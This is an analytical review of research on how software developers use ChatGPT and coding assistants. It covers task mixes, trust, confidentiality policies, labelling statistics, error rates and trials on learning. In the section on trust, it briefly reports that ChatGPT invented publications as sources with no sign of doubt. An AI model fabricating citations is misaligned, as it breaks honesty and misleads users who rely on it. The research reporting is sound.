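Sixteen of the 24 participants reported what the paper calls high or moderate trust in ChatGPT's answers. The survey offered six options, from no trust to complete trust, and these 16 chose either "moderate trust" or the option just below the top, which was labelled "some trust". "High" is a generous description of that option, since many English speakers would take "some" to mean less than "moderate". The other eight chose one of the three lowest options, and nobody chose complete trust.

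Participants with low trust complained mainly about the lack of sources. ChatGPT gave none by default, and when users asked for one, it often invented a publication with no sign of doubt. Some of these participants stopped using it for work because of this. Others kept using it as a starting point and said they checked its suggestions carefully.

People who used ChatGPT to learn worried least about sources and generally trusted its answers a lot. That is a risk, because someone new to a subject is least able to notice a mistake. Participant 16, an Android developer, thought that anyone who didn't understand the basics should be strongly discouraged from using it. But only five people had training dialogues, and many of their questions were about basic ideas with plenty of public explanations, so GPT-3.5 may well have answered most of them correctly.

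Engineers who asked ChatGPT for new artifacts trusted it less than those who used it to brainstorm or modify something. The researchers suggest this is because requests for new artifacts often lacked context and because mistakes in the results were easy to see, for example when code didn't compile. If visibility is the main reason, the engineers were more wary of answers whose mistakes would have shown up anyway than of explanations that nothing else would test. The study is too small to establish this, but the pattern would fit the concern that errors in advice are harder to catch than errors in code.

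The study can't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced, because Khojah and colleagues chose to examine how the dialogues went and how people experienced them, and didn't check whether the answers were right. An engineer with moderate trust could have relied on good answers or accepted several bad ones. Counting cases of over-reliance would require knowing which answers were wrong and what the engineers did with them.

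### Company rules and confidential code

Some prompts lacked context because the more cautious participants, concerned about confidentiality, left out details that ChatGPT needed for a useful answer. Others freely pasted in production code, which runs a company's live products. The researchers couldn't establish whether these engineers had permission, didn't know the rules or were ignoring them. OpenAI only announced ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid service with privacy protections for companies, in August 2023, after the study had ended.

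Khojah, Mohamad and Erlenhov interviewed managers at 11 companies in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and India for *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2026). Nearly all of them feared that engineers would put customer data or intellectual property into a prompt, and all treated customer data as sensitive.

The companies differed in how closely they guarded their code. An aviation company regarded its source code as its main asset and kept it secret. A maker of eye-tracking technology let Cursor index much of its code because that made the tool work better. Some companies are more relaxed about their code because their valuable property is the data they have collected.

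Rules about data can also limit which tasks are possible. Engineers who aren't allowed to share production code may be unable to ask a chatbot to repair or refactor it, but they can still ask general questions or request new code from a description. Such a rule could therefore increase the share of expert consultation in a company. The size of this effect is unknown because the engineers in the 2023 study worked under a mixture of rules and the paper doesn't break down its results by employer.

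Three of the 11 companies, two in aviation and one in the automotive industry, didn't use chatbots for software development. Where the rules covered this kind of work, they allowed uses such as writing emails. Companies using free chatbots mainly restricted what staff could type, because the provider may train its models on those conversations. Companies with paid licences usually required staff to use the approved chatbot with particular settings, such as turning off training on their data. One IT services company blocked all other chatbots with a firewall.

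Most of the companies announced their rules by word of mouth, email or a general message, often just telling staff not to share confidential information. Managers at the smaller firms said this had caused no misunderstandings. But an engineer with a failing program still has to decide whether part of its code is confidential, and two careful people could decide differently. None of the policies specified consequences for breaking the rules.

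### A colleague or a chatbot

The research group used the same 180 dialogues again in a second paper. *From Human-to-Human to Human-to-Bot Conversations in Software Engineering* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner, 2024) compares conversations with a colleague, with an older chatbot that recognises a fixed set of requests, and with a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

The paper illustrates the differences with an invented junior developer, Alex, who needs to handle an error from a login service. She checks that her colleague Kevin has worked on that part of the program, then asks him how to detect the error. He explains the idea in a sentence, and she doesn't need to describe the project because he already works on it. The older chatbot can show her the latest issue and post a comment asking Kevin for help, but it can't solve the problem. With ChatGPT, she pastes in the code, tells it what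 role to take, and gets back corrected code that she has to check.

Most of the real engineers used ChatGPT more the way Alex uses Kevin. The engineers asked for guidance or explanation in 123 of the 180 dialogues (68%), the combined total for consultation and training. Alex's request for finished code belongs to the other 32%.

The second paper adds two counts. Engineers gave context, such as production code or knowledge of their field, in 62 cases, and told ChatGPT whether its suggestions met their expectations in 30. The paper calls these cases "prompts" and reports them as 34% and 16%, but those percentages only fit a total of 180, the number of dialogues. Out of the 580 prompts in the data, they would be about 11% and 5%. If the paper was counting dialogues, as it probably was, about two thirds of them contained no information about the engineer's own project, so ChatGPT had far less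 information than a colleague would have had.

The 30 cases of feedback came from 12 of the 24 participants. Khojah and colleagues think this resembles how people respond to one another in conversation. It may, but the first paper found that feedback in artifact dialogues was usually negative and pointed out a fault in the result. Telling a tool that its code calls a nonexistent function is also a practical way to get better code.

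The paper concludes that chatbots can't replace conversations with colleagues. It argues that colleagues build trust through shared experience, that asking Kevin a question helps him and the person asking get to know each other, and that people don't usually worry about privacy when they ask him. These points are reasonable, but the evidence for them comes from earlier research and the story about Alex. The researchers didn't record any conversations between the 24 engineers and their colleagues, so they couldn't see which questions had moved to ChatGPT.

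In the thesis *Understanding and Evaluating Chatbot Interactions in Software Engineering*, which includes both papers, Khojah (2025) urges practitioners to collaborate with chatbots instead of treating them as automation tools. The 24 engineers were already using ChatGPT mainly for guidance. It would take a comparison of how their work turned out to tell whether they would have done better to delegate more or less of it.

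## Comparing the task mix across studies

The engineers Khojah and colleagues studied asked ChatGPT for guidance about twice as often as they asked it to make or change something. Researchers studying other developers report quite different task mixes (the share of recorded use that goes to each kind of task). Developers may have wanted different things from different tools. But some researchers count whole conversations while others count single messages, and they use anywhere from three to twenty labels, so the percentages would differ even if all developers behaved alike.

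*Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (Das, Mondal and Roy, 2024) sorted 289 ChatGPT conversations that developers linked to in GitHub issues. The table compares its results with those for the 24 engineers, for editor assistants and for coding agents.

| Study | Tool | Period | Unit | Labelling | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | March to July 2023 | 180 dialogues | Two researchers together, one label each | Expert consultation 62.2%, artifact manipulation 31.7%, training 6.1% |
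| Das and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | May 2023 to August 2024 | 289 conversations | Two researchers, one label each | Ideation 25.26%, synthesis 18.69%, debugging 17.65%, understanding 15.22% |
| *Programming by Chat* | Editor assistants (Cursor, GitHub Copilot) | September 2024 to March 2026 | 74,998 messages | Language model, several labels allowed | Code authoring 34.53%, failure reports 24.00%, inquiry 19.17% |
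| Baumann and colleagues (SWE-chat) | Coding agents, mostly Claude Code | January to September 2026 | About 229,000 prompts | Language model, one label each | Other 31.5%, understanding code 18.2%, git 12.6%, creating code 12.1%, debugging 12.1% |

The table seems to show advice shrinking from 62% of use to less than 20% as the tools gained access to the code. Some of that drop is probably real, but how much depends on what each label includes.

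### Which requests belong together

In Das and colleagues' scheme, ideation means asking for possible approaches to an issue, often without any code in the answer. Synthesis means describing what a program should do and having ChatGPT write it. The other labels are debugging, understanding, refactoring (about 13%), validation (checking an assumption; 5.19%) and a small miscellaneous group.

Ideation comes first partly because of how the researchers grouped their labels. They merged ideation, role-taking and brainstorming because the three meant much the same thing, but kept synthesis and refactoring separate, although both usually produce code. Synthesis and refactoring together make up 92 of the 289 conversations (31.8%), against 73 for ideation. Even with those two kept separate, ideation leads synthesis by only 19 conversations, and the researchers chose the sample size to give a margin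 of error of five percentage points.

The studies are easier to compare using a cruder distinction between developers wanting advice and wanting something done. Ideation, understanding and validation, which count as advice, make up 45.7% of the GitHub conversations. Debugging could count as either, because the study's definition includes both finding the cause of a fault and producing the fix. Advice rises to 63.3% if all debugging is included, close to the 62.2% for the 24 engineers, but is a minority if none is.

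For editor assistants, inquiry and validation together cover at most 23.2% of messages. Adding every failure report, however the developer phrased it, brings the total to at most 47.2%, still less than half.

The agent prompts are harder to classify. Understanding existing code or behaviour is the most common specific request in SWE-chat, at 18.2%, but creating, debugging, refactoring, testing and connecting code, together with git work, make up 50.3%. The remaining 31.5% is "other", partly because the model labelled each prompt without seeing the conversation around it, and a reply such as "do the second one" could refer to any kind of task. Leaving out "other" raises understanding to 26.6%, but that assumes the "other" prompts have the same mix of tasks as the rest. These data are too weak to reject that assumption, but short replies often just continue existing work, so 26.6% may be too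 high.

 Advice would come close to half of all agent prompts only if nearly everything in "other" were a request for advice.

### Twenty labels for 74,998 messages

*Programming by Chat* built its labels from the messages themselves. Three of the researchers read 300 messages together and drafted a first set. In each of three further rounds, a language model applied the current labels to every message, and the researchers read at least 40 messages under each label to see where the definitions failed. They added or substantially revised nine labels in the first round, five in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth, so they stopped.

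The final scheme has 20 labels in seven groups. Besides code authoring, failure reports and inquiry, the other groups are delegation of other work, such as running commands or writing documents (16.48%), giving context or rules (14.08%), steering the session with messages like "continue" (11.47%), and validation (3.99%). A message can have several labels. For example, a developer who points the assistant to a settings file and asks it to set up a database connection is both giving context and requesting code. About 30% of messages have more than one label, and the average is 1.33 labels per message.

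The seven shares therefore add up to 123.7%. Dividing each share by that total gives 15.5% of all group labels for inquiry and 27.9% for code authoring. These figures don't show which labels coders would have chosen if they had been limited to one per message.

Code authoring also includes more than requests for new code. Only 5.86% of messages ask for something new, while 24.84% ask for changes to code that already exists or is in progress. Another 7.21% correct the assistant when its code runs but isn't what the developer meant. A developer who asks for a web page and then sends six messages about its layout adds seven messages to code authoring, but would add only one dialogue in a study that counts dialogues.

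In the logs, requests for something new make up 15.89% of opening messages but only 4.03% of later ones, so counting only the first message of each session would nearly triple their share. The researchers also grouped the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages by the order of their labels. About 16% of these sessions fell into a group centred on planning and understanding, in which half the messages were inquiries. The groups overlap a great deal, so 16% is only a rough estimate of how many sessions are mainly about advice.

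### What kappa and F1 measure

GPT-5 mini labelled all the messages. For each one, it received the definitions, the developer's previous message and the assistant's latest reply. To test it, two researchers separately labelled 400 messages, 20 drawn for each label, and then settled their disagreements.

Cohen's kappa measures how consistently the two people applied the labels before they discussed them. Some agreement happens by chance, and kappa discounts it:

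κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 messages is a failure report. Each says yes to 20, and they agree on 90. If each had chosen those 20 at random, they would be expected to agree on 68, with 4 where both said yes and 64 where both said no. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The average kappa across the study's 20 labels was 0.669, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

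F1 measures how closely the model matched the labels the two people settled on. It combines precision, the share of the model's uses of a label that were right, with recall, the share of the correct cases that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Average F1 was 0.802, precision 0.774 and recall 0.851. Recall is higher than precision when a model applies a label more often than the researchers do. With exactly these values, it would apply a label about 110 times for every 100 times they would. That ratio may not hold for the whole collection, because rare labels are much more common in the test sample than in the logs.

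Kappa values from different studies are not directly comparable. Baumann and colleagues' two annotators chose the same intent for 68 of 90 prompts (75.6%), giving a kappa of 0.709. This is higher than the kappa in the invented example, where people agreed 90% of the time, because two people choosing among many labels seldom agree by chance. The model that labelled SWE-chat's prompts matched the agreed human label in 76 of 100 cases.

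Das and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.67 on their first 40 conversations. After discussing and merging labels, they labelled the same 40 again and reached 0.925. Their kappa of 0.821 on the remaining conversations is a better guide to how well they agreed, because they had just discussed the first 40 when they relabelled them.

In the large collections, labelling errors matter far more than sampling error. A simple margin of error for the share of code authoring among 74,998 messages is about a third of a percentage point. A model that mislabels messages as often as this one did in the test could easily shift that share by more.

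### Recounting the 24 engineers' week

For Khojah and colleagues' 180 dialogues, the luck of sampling matters much more, and so does the choice of unit. Multiplying the number of dialogues for each purpose by their average length gives an estimate of the prompts. Consultation's share is its own total divided by the sum for artifact manipulation, consultation and training:

(112 × 2.47) ÷ (57 × 3.12 + 112 × 2.47 + 11 × 4.00) = 276.6 ÷ 498.5 ≈ 55.5%

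Engineers sought guidance from ChatGPT in 62.2% of their dialogues, but these consultations made up only 55.5% of what they typed because they were the shortest dialogues. Artifact manipulation accounted for 31.7% of dialogues and 35.7% of what engineers typed, and training for 6.1% and 8.8%. Neither measure shows how much time engineers spent on each type of task.

The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* independent cases is:

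1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.622 × 0.378 ÷ 180) ≈ 0.071

That gives a range from about 55% to 69%. But the dialogues weren't independent, because each engineer contributed seven or eight on average, and someone who asked for guidance in one dialogue probably did so in others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of dialogues per person and ρ is how alike one person's dialogues are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (all the same).

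The paper doesn't report ρ, so any value here is an assumption. With *m* at 7.5 and ρ at 0.1, the margin of error grows from 7.1 to 9.1 points. With ρ at 0.3, it grows to 12.2 points, giving a range of 50% to 74%, and the 180 dialogues would provide about as much information as 61 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the engineers were a random sample and all contributed equally. They were volunteers, seven of them from one company, and a margin of error can't correct for that.

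### Comments that credit an AI

The choice of source can change the result more than any of this arithmetic. For *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) searched Python and JavaScript files for code comments (notes programmers leave for human readers) that mention AI, such as one crediting Claude with writing a function. They classified 500 of these comments by hand, and 97 didn't identify the task. Of the other 403, 362 (89.8%) concerned implementation, meaning that AI had helped produce working code.

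Nearly all of these comments concern requests for code, which may partly reflect how the comments were found. The search combined the names of AI tools with verbs such as "generated", "written", "created" and "suggested", which people mostly use for something the tool produced. A developer who asks ChatGPT to explain an error and then fixes it herself has little reason to leave a comment. If she asks which of two databases to use, she may have no line of code to attach a comment to.

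The 89.82% figure for implementation is also less exact than it looks. The counts for the five tasks add up to 447, not 403, so some comments seem to have more than one label, although the coders were supposed to settle on one. Implementation makes up 81% of the 447 labels. When the researchers used two language models to label the full collection, implementation made up only 72.04% of 25,193 comments, and improvements to existing code made up 16.03%, compared with 4.96% of the 403.

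Implementation's share also fell between December 2022 and March 2026, while the share of comments crediting AI with ideas or knowledge grew fastest. Al Mujahid and colleagues think developers increasingly use AI for reasoning and design. Another possibility is that developers stopped crediting AI for ordinary code once having AI write such code became normal.

### ChatGPT users in computer occupations

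OpenAI has data on ordinary ChatGPT use, including conversations that users did not choose to share. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer service, up to July 2025. The HBS AI Institute reports that the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations and that no one on the research team saw the messages.

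Search Engine Land reports that, across all users, 49% of use was "asking" for advice or information, 40% was "doing", which includes drafting, planning and programming, and 11% was "expressing". National Review reports that only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming.

*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from United Nations University, reports that the study found 57% of messages in computer and mathematical occupations were related to work, the highest share of any group. This figure covers all work-related messages, so it is not comparable with Khojah and colleagues' 62.2%, which measures the share of advice. *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, also from United Nations University, reports a more relevant finding, that professional and technical users send more "asking" messages at work.

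That fits the 24 engineers' behaviour, but professional and technical users are a much wider group than software developers. The study also covers only the consumer service. By 2025 a developer could do all her coding in Cursor and use ChatGPT only for questions, so she would appear in OpenAI's data as someone who wanted only advice.

### A survey and a log from the same company

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compares what the company's staff reported with what they did. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, its AI model. Of the respondents, 55% said they used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding code and 37% for building new features.

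The company also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The share of transcripts involving new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share involving design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. When the researchers gave each August transcript a single label, new features were the most common task, ahead of debugging and understanding code. New features had ranked third in the survey.

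The two results can both be right. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people how often they did each task, with options from "never" to "daily", so someone who debugs once a day counts the same as someone who debugs twenty times a day. If ten developers each debug one fault a day with the agent, and four of them also use it for five pieces of feature work a day, a survey would find that all ten debug daily and only four build features. The log for one day would contain ten debugging sessions and twenty feature sessions.

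The survey also differed from the transcripts in covering all use of Claude, not just Claude Code, and its answers weren't anonymous. The transcripts came from teams across the company, not only from the 132 people who answered the survey. The transcript data show only each task's share of the total, so a task's percentage can fall even when people do more of it.

The task mix varied widely between teams using the same agent in the same month. Understanding code made up 48.9% of the security team's use, while building new features made up 54.6% of use by the team that trains new models. Two studies that each recruited from a different one of these teams would reach very different conclusions.

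### Does advice dominate?

Advice dominates developers' use of AI in some settings, but not in general. It dominates for the 24 engineers, whether counted by dialogue or by prompt, and may do so in the ChatGPT conversations in GitHub issues, depending on how debugging is classified. It doesn't dominate for editor assistants, even under assumptions that favor it, and probably doesn't for agents.

Perhaps, then, advice dominated in 2023 only because a chat page couldn't access the code. This explanation has some support, since an engineer using ChatGPT had to copy code in and out by hand, which made large changes more tedious than questions. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also finds that people get more explanations from its chat product than from Claude Code.

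But access to the code can't be the whole explanation. Claude Code could edit files in both February and August 2025, yet the share of feature work at Anthropic more than doubled in between. Better models and changing habits are likelier causes. In later research covering seven months of Claude Code use, Anthropic found that debugging's share of sessions fell by nearly half, again with the same kind of tool. The differences between Anthropic's teams show that the job matters too. The studies in the table differ in the people they observed as well as the tool, from company engineers in 2023 to the owners of mostly one-person public projects and early adopters of a logging tool.

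An agent's access to the code also gives developers new things to ask about. In *Programming by Chat*, developers ask about the current state of the project or its existing code in 8.19% of messages, slightly more than the 7.81% in which they ask for plans or design advice. Although agents can read and change a whole project, the most common specific request in SWE-chat is still for help understanding code.

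To isolate the effect of how developers access the model, researchers would need to record the same developers using a chat page and an editor assistant over the same weeks, with the same model, and label both records the same way. None of these studies does that. Their results suggest that questions make up a larger share of developers' requests on a chat page than in a tool that can edit their code, but they don't show how much of the difference the tool itself causes.

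## Explanation and learning: asking what code does and how to proceed

Developers still ask for explanations when the AI can edit the code itself. How they use the answer and how a mistake in it would show up depend on what they asked. Shen and Tamkin recorded developers using a chat assistant while learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). The published prompts include examples of four common requests.

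### Four requests and how their answers fail

The first is "explain this code". One developer, pleased with a result, asked for "a really brief overview of the general idea behind all of this". A developer may use such an overview to decide whether the code suits her or where to change it. Running the program won't expose a mistake in the overview, because the program doesn't depend on it. To check it, she would have to read the code, or use the overview to predict what the program will do with some input and then try it.

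Another developer asked for help with an error message: "I'm getting a notimplementederror for delayed_hello". The usual next step is to change something and run the program again. If the same error returns, ChatGPT's explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. The error disappearing is weaker evidence that the explanation was right, since some changes hide an error without removing its cause.

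The answer to a how-to question can be very easy to check. A developer whose task required a pause of 2.1 seconds asked, "can trio.sleep use partial seconds?" Running the code with that number would answer the question. Broader how-to questions made up much of the expert consultation among the 24 engineers, and their answers are harder to check because a recommended method may work at once and still be slow, insecure or out of date.

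The last request is "teach me this subject", which is the aim of a training dialogue. One developer asked whether Trio had parallels with asyncio, a better-known library. She may not use the answer until weeks later, in a different program. If it is wrong, no error message will appear when she reads it, though the documentation or a colleague could correct it. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) points out that students have no easy automated way to test explanations of theory. In the paper's long-answer test, GPT-4o earned the top grade for 58.4% of its explanations.

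### Understanding code came first at IBM

In mid-2024 IBM released an AI code assistant for its own staff to use in their editors, and more than 12,000 developers started using it. Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed users for *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*. Among respondents who had used the assistant in the previous two weeks, 71.9% had asked it to explain code and 68.5% had asked general programming questions. Fewer had used it to generate code (55.6%), documentation (39.6%) or tests (35.7%), although the researchers had expected code generation to be a top use.

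One respondent mainly wanted explanations of colleagues' code and of their own code when it didn't work as expected. Some technical writers used the assistant to understand developers' code and vocabulary without interrupting the developers. Between 23% and 35% of respondents, depending on the type of output, said they had used what the assistant produced to learn something new.

Like the survey of Anthropic's staff, this one counts people rather than requests, so its percentages can't be compared with a task mix based on messages or conversations. Weisz and colleagues had no usage logs, because privacy concerns kept them from seeing prompts, answers or even the number of queries. The questionnaire listed generating code in the chat and through autocompletion as separate options, so the share of respondents who did either may be higher than 55.6%. Of the 669 respondents, 564 answered as part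 of a training programme for the assistant, where people might try every feature once.

The researchers also ran 15 usability sessions of about 40 minutes each. Participants solved a small programming problem and then had the assistant explain and document their code. Because the researchers told them which features to use, the sessions show how people reacted to the assistant but not what they would have asked it for on their own.

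One survey respondent refused to trust the assistant on unfamiliar topics unless it was close to 100% correct, and used it only for routine tasks. This rule is cautious, but it excludes the questions developers most need explained.

In one survey, understanding code came second to code generation, although the code generation category also included guidance on coding and code reviews. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people at a technology company in May 2025 for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. Over 65% of respondents said they had previously relied on Google for what they now asked an assistant.

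### Asking how a system behaves

In the logged editor-assistant sessions that *Programming by Chat* examines, questions about the developer's own project are more than twice as common as questions about general technical knowledge, which make up 3.56% of messages.

When developers asked about the project, they mostly asked what it does. One wrote, "How does the system determine the icon's latitude and longitude?" Others asked what a test result meant, or whether changing a number would have the effect they expected. Questions about particular code, such as "what is calling combinedUrlActions?", were comparatively rare. The researchers based this on a close reading of a sample of 80 such messages, so they don't give a percentage for each kind of question.

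They interpret the pattern as developers asking the assistant about the system instead of reading the code. It is well supported that developers ask about the system, but harder to establish from chat logs that they do so instead of reading the code, because the logs don't record what a developer read before or after she typed. In an editor, the code is open beside the chat, and she may ask about the icon to find out which file to read. She can also often test an answer about behaviour by moving the icon and watching what happens.

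### How often explanations are wrong, and how often readers notice

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested ChatGPT on 517 Stack Overflow questions, using GPT-3.5, the model the 24 engineers had used. They compared its answers with the human answers that the askers had accepted, and with documentation and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

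ChatGPT's error rate varied little by type of question. Its answers had errors for 55% of debugging questions, 53% of how-to questions and 52% of conceptual ones. The rate varied more with popularity, from 45% for the most viewed questions to 58% for the least viewed. The most common error was misunderstanding the question. For example, someone asked how to use public and private access modifiers in C++, which determine what parts of a program can use a piece of code, and ChatGPT explained the benefits of hiding code instead.

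The 52% figure is historical and was never an estimate for typical questions, because the researchers deliberately included about as many obscure questions as popular ones. They also counted an answer as incorrect if it contained a single false statement, even if its code worked.

They then asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. Participants could run the code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. Participants overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. Each person judged about five questions in 20 minutes, and ChatGPT had answered five of the eight available questions incorrectly, so the 39% comes from roughly 40 judgements. Experienced engineers working on their own code might do better, or might take less care than people whose only task was to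 judge answers.

If both rates applied to the same questions, about one answer in five (0.52 × 0.39) would contain an error that the reader missed. Better models make fewer errors, but readers could miss a larger share of them if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

Later tests measure only the first number, and their results depend heavily on what the model has to explain. GPT-4o averaged 50.7 and GPT-5 averaged 67.2 on the short factual programming questions in *CodeSimpleQA* (2025). Newer models make almost no mistakes on short pieces of code. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), three GPT-5.6 models answered all 60 exam-style questions about what a piece of code does. They got 25 to 27 out of 27 right when they had to predict the output without a list of options.

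Questions about real projects were much harder, at least for the models of 2025. For *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) turned code review comments from 13 open-source projects into 15 questions, and spent about 12 hours on the marking scheme for each. The best three of 20 models, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, scored 68% to 69%, mostly through partial credit. On average across the 20 models, 58.3% of responses contained a false statement. Those models are more than a year old by late 2026, and 15 questions are too few to compare models closely. Still, these questions are closer than the exam questions to what developers ask editor assistants.

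### A randomized trial with 52 developers

Even a correct explanation may leave a developer with little understanding if she doesn't think about it. To test what people learn when an assistant is available, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who had used Python for over a year but had never used Trio, and randomly assigned half to have AI help. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the trial, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half of each group had coded for at least seven years.

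After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search. One group also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Participants knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as possible. Nobody could use AI in the quiz, which had 14 questions on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

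In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. Shen and Tamkin's paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.01). With 26 people in each group, the approximate 95% range for d is 0.2 to 1.3, so the effect could be modest or very large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

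The gap between participants with and without AI was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by getting stuck. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI.

Members of the AI group sent 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code. Of the 25 members whose screen recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation. The researchers watched the recordings and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

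| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
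| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The trial didn't test whether asking for explanations protects learning, because it randomly assigned access to the assistant but let participants choose how to use it. Someone curious about Trio, or already comfortable with similar libraries, may ask more conceptual questions and also do better on a quiz. Anthropic's summary also states that this part of the analysis doesn't establish a causal link.

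### Finding errors in code built with a chatbot

The quiz tested knowledge of a new library. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), a study at the University of Rostock, instead examines how well people understand the particular code they have just built with a chatbot.

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one small Java program alone and another with a chatbot (the open model Qwen3-32B). For a third program, they only read the description. The researchers randomized the order and which task went with which condition. Comparing each person's results across conditions removes much of the variation in skill that makes small studies unreliable.

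The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Participants had not known about this task in advance, so they had no reason to study the code unusually closely.

Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had built with the chatbot and 66.9% in code they had never seen. With four errors in each of their own programs, the difference between the first two is about a third of an error per person. After adjusting for experience, task and order, the researchers estimated that participants needed 32.5 seconds per error in their own code, 41.6 in chatbot-built code and 87.2 in unseen code. (One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison between their own and unseen code.)

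Working with the chatbot therefore left people understanding the code better than they understood a stranger's. How much worse they did than with code they had written themselves is less certain. They spent an estimated 21.7% less time per error on self-written code, but the 95% range runs from about 1% to 38%. Part of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% for chatbot-built code.

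The chatbot cut average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, while searching for errors took only half a minute longer. For programs this small, the chatbot is worth using if missing slightly more errors is acceptable. The experiment can't show whether the same is true for a large system that someone has to maintain for years.

Oertel and colleagues also found that people who kept more of the chatbot's code were slower to find errors, as were those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. As in the table of Trio users, people chose these habits themselves, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

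### Does explanation build understanding or replace reading?

It is plausible that explanations build understanding, but the evidence comes mainly from comparing people who chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The most relevant group had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions, so their approach differed from full delegation only in the questions. They scored 86%, but there were only two of them. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions also worked through many errors by themselves, so their scores don't isolate the benefit of the explanations.

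The randomized comparisons show that people tend to understand less when AI does more of the writing. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either a coding agent or a limited chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. Agent users did better on the game but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. They had received summaries of what the agent had done and could review each edit, so automatic explanations were not enough to close the gap. Within the agent group, students who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, but they chose to work that way, so those habits may not have caused the difference.

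None of these experiments assigned people to ask for explanations. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive either code alone or code with explanations from the same assistant, then test both groups without AI. Usage logs can't replace such a test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the datasets with millions of observations don't measure learning, and that most experiments measuring it have at most about a thousand participants.

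Whether explanation replaces reading also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. In the Trio and Rostock experiments, participants would have written the code themselves, which is a demanding way to get to know it. Without an explanation, a developer who inherits a colleague's program has to read it, ask someone, or change it without understanding it. An explanation that leads her to the right file could increase how much she reads.

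*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) is closer to her situation because its participants changed an existing program with and without GitHub Copilot. Their average comprehension scores were similar: 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without. One participant said Copilot let them write code without understanding what other parts of the program it affected. But several said they had used Copilot to generate code, not to understand the program, so the result is weak evidence about developers who ask for explanations.

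## Debugging: handing over the error

Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed seven professional developers and studied recordings of five more who stream their coding online. All 17 tasks involved the developers' own projects. Developers reproduced the fault, built a mental picture of how the relevant part of the program behaved, wrote a fix and checked it. Building the picture took the most work. They learned only as much as the fix required, and often started with vague suspicions that they refined as they went.

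A developer can hand the middle two steps to a chatbot. Participant 6 in the 2023 study, who built features for an e-learning company's web application, pasted in some code with its error message and asked ChatGPT to fix it. ChatGPT explained the error and supplied new code. The developer replied that the new code called a function that did not exist, and ChatGPT supplied a revised version. The example Khojah and colleagues published doesn't show whether that version worked.

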